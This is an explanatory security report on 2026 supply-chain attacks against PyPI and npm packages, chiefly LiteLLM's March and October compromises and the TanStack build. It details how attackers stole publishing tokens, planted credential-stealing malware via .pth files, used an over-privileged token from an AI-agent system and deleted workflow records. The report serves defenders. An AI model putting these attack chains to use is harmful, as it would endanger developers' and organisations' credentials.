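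The malware was a worm that spread from one project to the next, reaching more than 170 packages, including some published by the AI company Mistral. PyPI describes the usual cycle, in which attackers steal publishing tokens from developers' machines and use them to infect the packages those developers maintain. LiteLLM reported that two PyPI packages were also affected, one of them version 2.4.6 of `mistralai`, Mistral's Python library. The malware in that version ran when a program imported the library. LiteLLM's gateway can send requests to Mistral's models, but it was not affected because it uses ordinary HTTP instead of the library.

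### Accurate records of a compromised build

The TanStack packages carried valid attestations, but the build was not at SLSA Level 3. Several reports wrongly described the attestations as Level 3. SLSA puts npm's built-in provenance at Level 2, which requires no isolation, and TanStack's pipeline broke all three isolation rules. A pull request changed the release's cache, the attacker's code survived from one run to the next, and the build exposed the identity used for signing.

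The attestations were also accurate. Provenance records where and how a build ran, and GitHub's hosted machine had run that workflow from that repository. An attacker's code inside the build didn't make those details false.

The SLSA project's argument holds up, although the project has a reason to make it, because otherwise its highest build level would have failed in public. A platform that lets a pull request alter a release's cache breaks the rule against doing so. It is less certain that Level 3 would have protected TanStack's users. The attacker got in because a stranger's code ran with the repository's privileges. SLSA doesn't cover that mistake, and an attacker who couldn't alter the cache might have used it to steal publishing credentials instead.

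Users who accept packages only from an expected builder and repository would have accepted these too. A better clue was that both workflow runs that published malware failed. The workflow's tests had caught a problem, yet new packages appeared on npm while the runs were in progress. SLSA notes that an alert for releases from failed runs could have shortened the exposure by hours. The standard tools for verifying provenance don't check whether a run succeeded.

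### LiteLLM in March: a scanner with access to the publishing keys

LiteLLM had already suffered a simpler attack. Its pipeline used the vulnerability scanner Trivy without pinning it to a fixed version. Attackers had compromised Trivy, and when the pipeline ran the altered scanner, it could read LiteLLM's publishing credentials, as Dholakia and Jaff explain in *Security Townhall Updates* (2026). The scanner didn't need those credentials, but it could read them because every stage of the pipeline shared one environment, which held permanent secrets for publishing to PyPI, Docker Hub and GHCR (GitHub's container registry).

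At 10:39 UTC on 24 March 2026, the attackers uploaded version 1.82.7 directly to PyPI, bypassing LiteLLM's pipeline. Version 1.82.8 soon followed. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), version 1.82.7 had malicious code in the gateway's server program, and version 1.82.8 also had a file called `litellm_init.pth`. Python reads `.pth` files whenever it starts, so the malware could run on a machine where nobody had started the gateway. It looked for cloud credentials, SSH keys, database passwords and Kubernetes tokens, encrypted them and sent them to `models.litellm.cloud`, a domain unrelated to the project.

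The official Docker image did not contain the malware, because LiteLLM builds it with pinned dependencies and without the two PyPI packages. Operators who built their own images that day with an unpinned `pip install litellm` did not have this protection. The official image also stayed free of malware because the attackers seem not to have tried to replace it. They probably could have, since the scanner could read LiteLLM's credentials for publishing images.

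PyPI reports that the malicious versions were available for 2 hours and 32 minutes. This is much more convincing than LiteLLM's figure of about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them, which its founders repeated at their town hall. If LiteLLM were right, the packages would already have been gone for 39 minutes when PyPI received its first report of them. PyPI also counted 119,000 downloads, which is too many for 40 minutes. At LiteLLM's normal rate of about 1,700 installations a minute, there would have been only 68,000 in that time, even if every one had fetched the malware.

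The difference matters to anyone searching old logs. LiteLLM tells users to check installations made between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC, which covers both figures. But the same page's scripts for searching build logs stop at 12:44 by default. By PyPI's count, the packages were available until about 13:11, so anyone who ran the scripts unchanged could miss installations from the last 27 minutes.

*LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, August 2026) reported that the malicious releases may have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organisations and hundreds of thousands of automated pipelines. The headline states the exposure as fact, but the finding is only that it was possible. Investigators later linked the March attack to a group called TeamPCP, and Australian police have charged two men alleged to be members.

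### What LiteLLM changed after March

LiteLLM stopped publishing for a week and rebuilt its pipeline. It hired Google's Mandiant to investigate, and compared its recent releases with the source code they were supposed to come from. LiteLLM's *v1.83.0* describes the first release from the new pipeline.

The changes dealt well with the causes of the March attack. In *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM*, Dholakia lists separate environments for security scans and tests, and a separate repository for releases, so a compromised scanner should no longer find publishing credentials. LiteLLM also adopted PyPI's Trusted Publishing, in which PyPI accepts a release from a named workflow and issues a token that expires too soon for a thief to keep for later use. The developers pinned the outside tools in their GitHub workflows, deleted about 6,000 old branches and began signing their container images. They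 planned to add SLSA provenance later.

LiteLLM's developers also brought in Veria Labs to audit the gateway and started a bug bounty. Both mainly addressed a different risk, flaws in the gateway's code. The most serious vulnerability LiteLLM listed as fixed in version 1.83.0 was a login bypass that affected only gateways with one optional setting turned on. That was worth finding, but a tester who studies the gateway's code may not learn that its developers have left a working key on the internet.

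Dholakia and Jaff had said that signing was meant to stop attackers who used stolen registry credentials, altered a published file or moved a tag. All of these attackers work outside the release pipeline. The new defences also depended heavily on GitHub, which controlled who could change the code, who could start a release and which workflow PyPI would trust. Anyone with enough control over LiteLLM's GitHub account could get past most of these defences at once.

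### The key that LiteLLM did not revoke

On 27 May 2026 somebody at LiteLLM put a configuration file in a public repository. It contained the master key to an internal system that ran AI agents. The developers quickly noticed, removed the file and decided to revoke the keys in it, but they never revoked the master key. An attacker used it 136 days later.

Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, explains why this was so damaging. The agents' job was to propose code changes on GitHub, which takes few privileges. But LiteLLM had given the system an unrestricted token belonging to the owner of its whole GitHub organisation. GitHub normally asks an owner to log in again before a sensitive change, but not when someone uses this type of token, because the owner has already passed two-factor login to create it.

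The times below come from Wang and from The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026).

| Time in October 2026 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 October | The attacker enters the agent system and takes the owner's token |
| 10 October, 22:11 to 22:12 | The attacker runs workflows on temporary branches to steal two engineers' tokens, then deletes the records |
| 21 October, 10:08 to 11:08 | The attacker overrides branch protection and points the release pipeline at `Berri-AI/litellm`, a lookalike of `BerriAI/litellm` |
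| 11:39 to 11:40 | The pipeline publishes version 1.107.0 on PyPI |
| 11:46 | The pipeline publishes the container images |
| 11:53 to 11:54 | The attacker deletes records of the release runs |
| 12:06 | Lidor Machluf of the security company Upwind reports the attack |
| Shortly before 13:00 | LiteLLM learns of it |
| 13:23 | PyPI quarantines the package |
| 14:20 | LiteLLM finishes removing the images or moving the tags back to clean ones |

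The attacker first tried to avoid notice by using several stolen identities to propose changes under one name and approve them under another. This failed for the release repository, where only a few people could approve changes. The attacker then used the owner's token to switch off the restrictions, which was much more conspicuous. Someone who saw an alert at 10:08 would have had an hour and a half to stop the release, but it was just after 3 a.m. in California.

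Releases normally needed an engineer to start them and a special account, locked to a physical device in LiteLLM's office, to approve them. LiteLLM had relaxed this rule the same week to publish fixes more often, so any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker had tokens from two engineers. Wang points out that the owner's token would have let the attacker relax the rule anyway. LiteLLM's first report said the attacker had to overcome "multiple independent security controls", but they were not independent, because one token could switch off several of them.

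The malicious images were tagged `v1.107.0`, `latest`, `main-latest` and `main-stable`, and according to KIberblick's *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (2026), they were on both Docker Hub and GHCR. The last three tags are meant to move with new releases, so an operator using `latest` could have received the malware without deciding to update, if a server downloaded the image again during those two and a half hours. LiteLLM's promise never to overwrite numbered tags gave no protection because `v1.107.0` was new.

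Singh (2026) analyzed the package in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*. As in March, the malware ran whenever Python started, and it stole the model providers' keys from the gateway's database as well as credentials from the machine. This time it also installed a back door that checked every hour for new instructions and downloaded more code. Removing the malicious package from PyPI did not remove the malware from machines that had already installed it.

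Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports Wiz's estimate of about 49,000 downloads. That is less than half the March figure, though PyPI made the earlier count and may have used a different method. Neither number measures how many organisations lost credentials. Within four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing which AI models could be reached with stolen Amazon credentials. Criminals use such accounts to run models at the victim's expense. No affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach by 26 October.

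### LiteLLM's response in October and November

LiteLLM locked its registries and removed every member from its GitHub organisation except one account it was confident the attacker had not touched. It then began revoking every token for every internal system and supplier, assuming the attacker had them all. Customers on the private enterprise release were not affected.

On 23 October, about three weeks before they stopped using stored keys, the developers replaced the key that signed their images. They published the new key on GitHub, where the attacker had recently had owner access, so operators had reason to want independent confirmation of the key. A week later, LiteLLM announced that GitHub now showed the commit containing the new key as verified.

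LiteLLM's image guide now describes `main-latest` and `main-stable` as deprecated and advises operators not to use `latest` in production.

### Which controls would have helped?

The next table shows how nine controls would have affected the three attacks, assuming each control was already in place and people acted on its results. "Limited" means that the control would have protected only some users. Many entries are judgements about attackers who might have changed their plans.

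| Control | LiteLLM, March | TanStack, May | LiteLLM, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check with a stored key | Stopped, if the key was outside the shared environment | Probably missed | Missed |
| Keyless signature check | Stopped | Missed | Missed |
| Digest pinning | Limited | Limited | Limited |
| Three-day update delay | Stopped | Probably stopped | Stopped |
| Two-person approval | Missed | Probably missed | Missed |
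| Level 3 builds | Stopped, if users demanded the provenance | Stopped this route | Missed, unless somebody checked the source |
| Source review records | Stopped, if users demanded them | Missed | Possibly stopped |
| Independent rebuilds | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |
| Prompt key revocation | Probably missed | Missed | Stopped this route |

In March the attackers uploaded packages from outside the pipeline, so they could not have obtained a keyless certificate in the name of LiteLLM's release workflow. A stored signing key would have been less reliable protection, because LiteLLM kept its other release secrets where the compromised scanner could read them and might well have kept the key there too.

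In October LiteLLM's own pipeline signed the malware with the genuine key. Cosign would still have accepted the image if LiteLLM had switched to keyless signing a month earlier. Operators now check the identity of a workflow in LiteLLM's release repository. The attacker altered that repository and ran a release from it, so the workflow would have received a genuine certificate.

With keyless signing, the attacker would still have had no key to copy. Although the attacker deleted the records of the release runs, the entry in Sigstore's public log would have remained. That entry would have helped investigators more than users, because it would have looked like one more release in a week when LiteLLM was publishing more often than usual.

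Operators who had pinned an older version by digest received no malware in any of the attacks, but pinning doesn't help someone choosing a new version on the day of an attack. Waiting three days before adopting a new release covers that case. PyPI quarantined both sets of LiteLLM packages within three hours. In October an outside researcher raised the alarm 26 minutes after publication, which suggests that the protection from a delay doesn't depend entirely on other users falling victim first.

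Requiring a second person's approval is a good safeguard against one careless or dishonest engineer. It is much weaker against an attacker who has stolen two engineers' tokens, because GitHub can't detect that one person is using both accounts. Requiring approval from the device in LiteLLM's office was a better safeguard, as long as no owner's token could be used to remove the requirement. In March the attackers bypassed approval by uploading to PyPI with a stolen token.

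**Level 3 and source records.** An isolated platform would have built October's malware correctly from the source it was given. Provenance could have exposed the attack if it had named `Berri-AI/litellm` and somebody had noticed the extra hyphen, which is much easier for a computer to catch than for a person. But it might not have named that repository, because LiteLLM keeps its release workflow and its source code in different repositories. Provenance that named only the workflow's repository would have looked normal.

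SLSA's separate Source Track records how each change entered a repository, including whether branch protection was on and who reviewed the change. The attacker failed to get a review for the change to the release repository and forced it through, so a user's policy requiring review records for both that repository and the source code could have rejected the release. Checking only the source code would be riskier, since the attacker controlled the lookalike repository and could have staged a review there with two accounts. In TanStack's case, the malicious code never entered the main source, so the review records for that source would have been in order.

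In **rebuilding from source**, an independent party, called a rebuilder, builds the same program from the public source on its own machines. This is the only control in the table that would have worked against all three attacks without extra conditions, because each project's public source was clean. Singh found that no public commit in LiteLLM's repository contained October's malware. One added line of configuration in the published source package revealed the tampering. It made the build tool include a folder called `cook`.

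Comparing a release with its source is difficult. LiteLLM's `v1.107.0` tag pointed to a commit whose configuration gave the version as 1.108.0, while the package mostly matched a later commit. Four other files also differed from the source, but only because LiteLLM's normal release process edits them. An automatic comparison would have to allow for those edits, or it would raise an alarm at every release. Users who install the rebuilder's version don't need the comparison, but they have to trust the rebuilder and wait for the rebuild. Rebuilding also doesn't protect them if the attacker gets malicious code into the public source.

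LiteLLM could have blocked the route used in October by revoking one key in May. Revoking a key takes very little work compared with Level 3 builds or a network of rebuilders, but it works only when somebody knows that the key has leaked. LiteLLM knew in May but apparently not in March. In the TanStack attack, nobody had time to revoke the token because the attacker used it during the run that created it.

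Revocation also depends on someone completing it, and at LiteLLM it remained incomplete for more than four months. A team can guard against this by testing each leaked key after its supposed revocation and keeping the incident open until the key no longer works. It can also limit each key's permissions so that a forgotten one is less dangerous. If the agents' token had only allowed them to propose changes to a few repositories, the attacker would still have got into the agent system but would have needed another way to reach the release pipeline.
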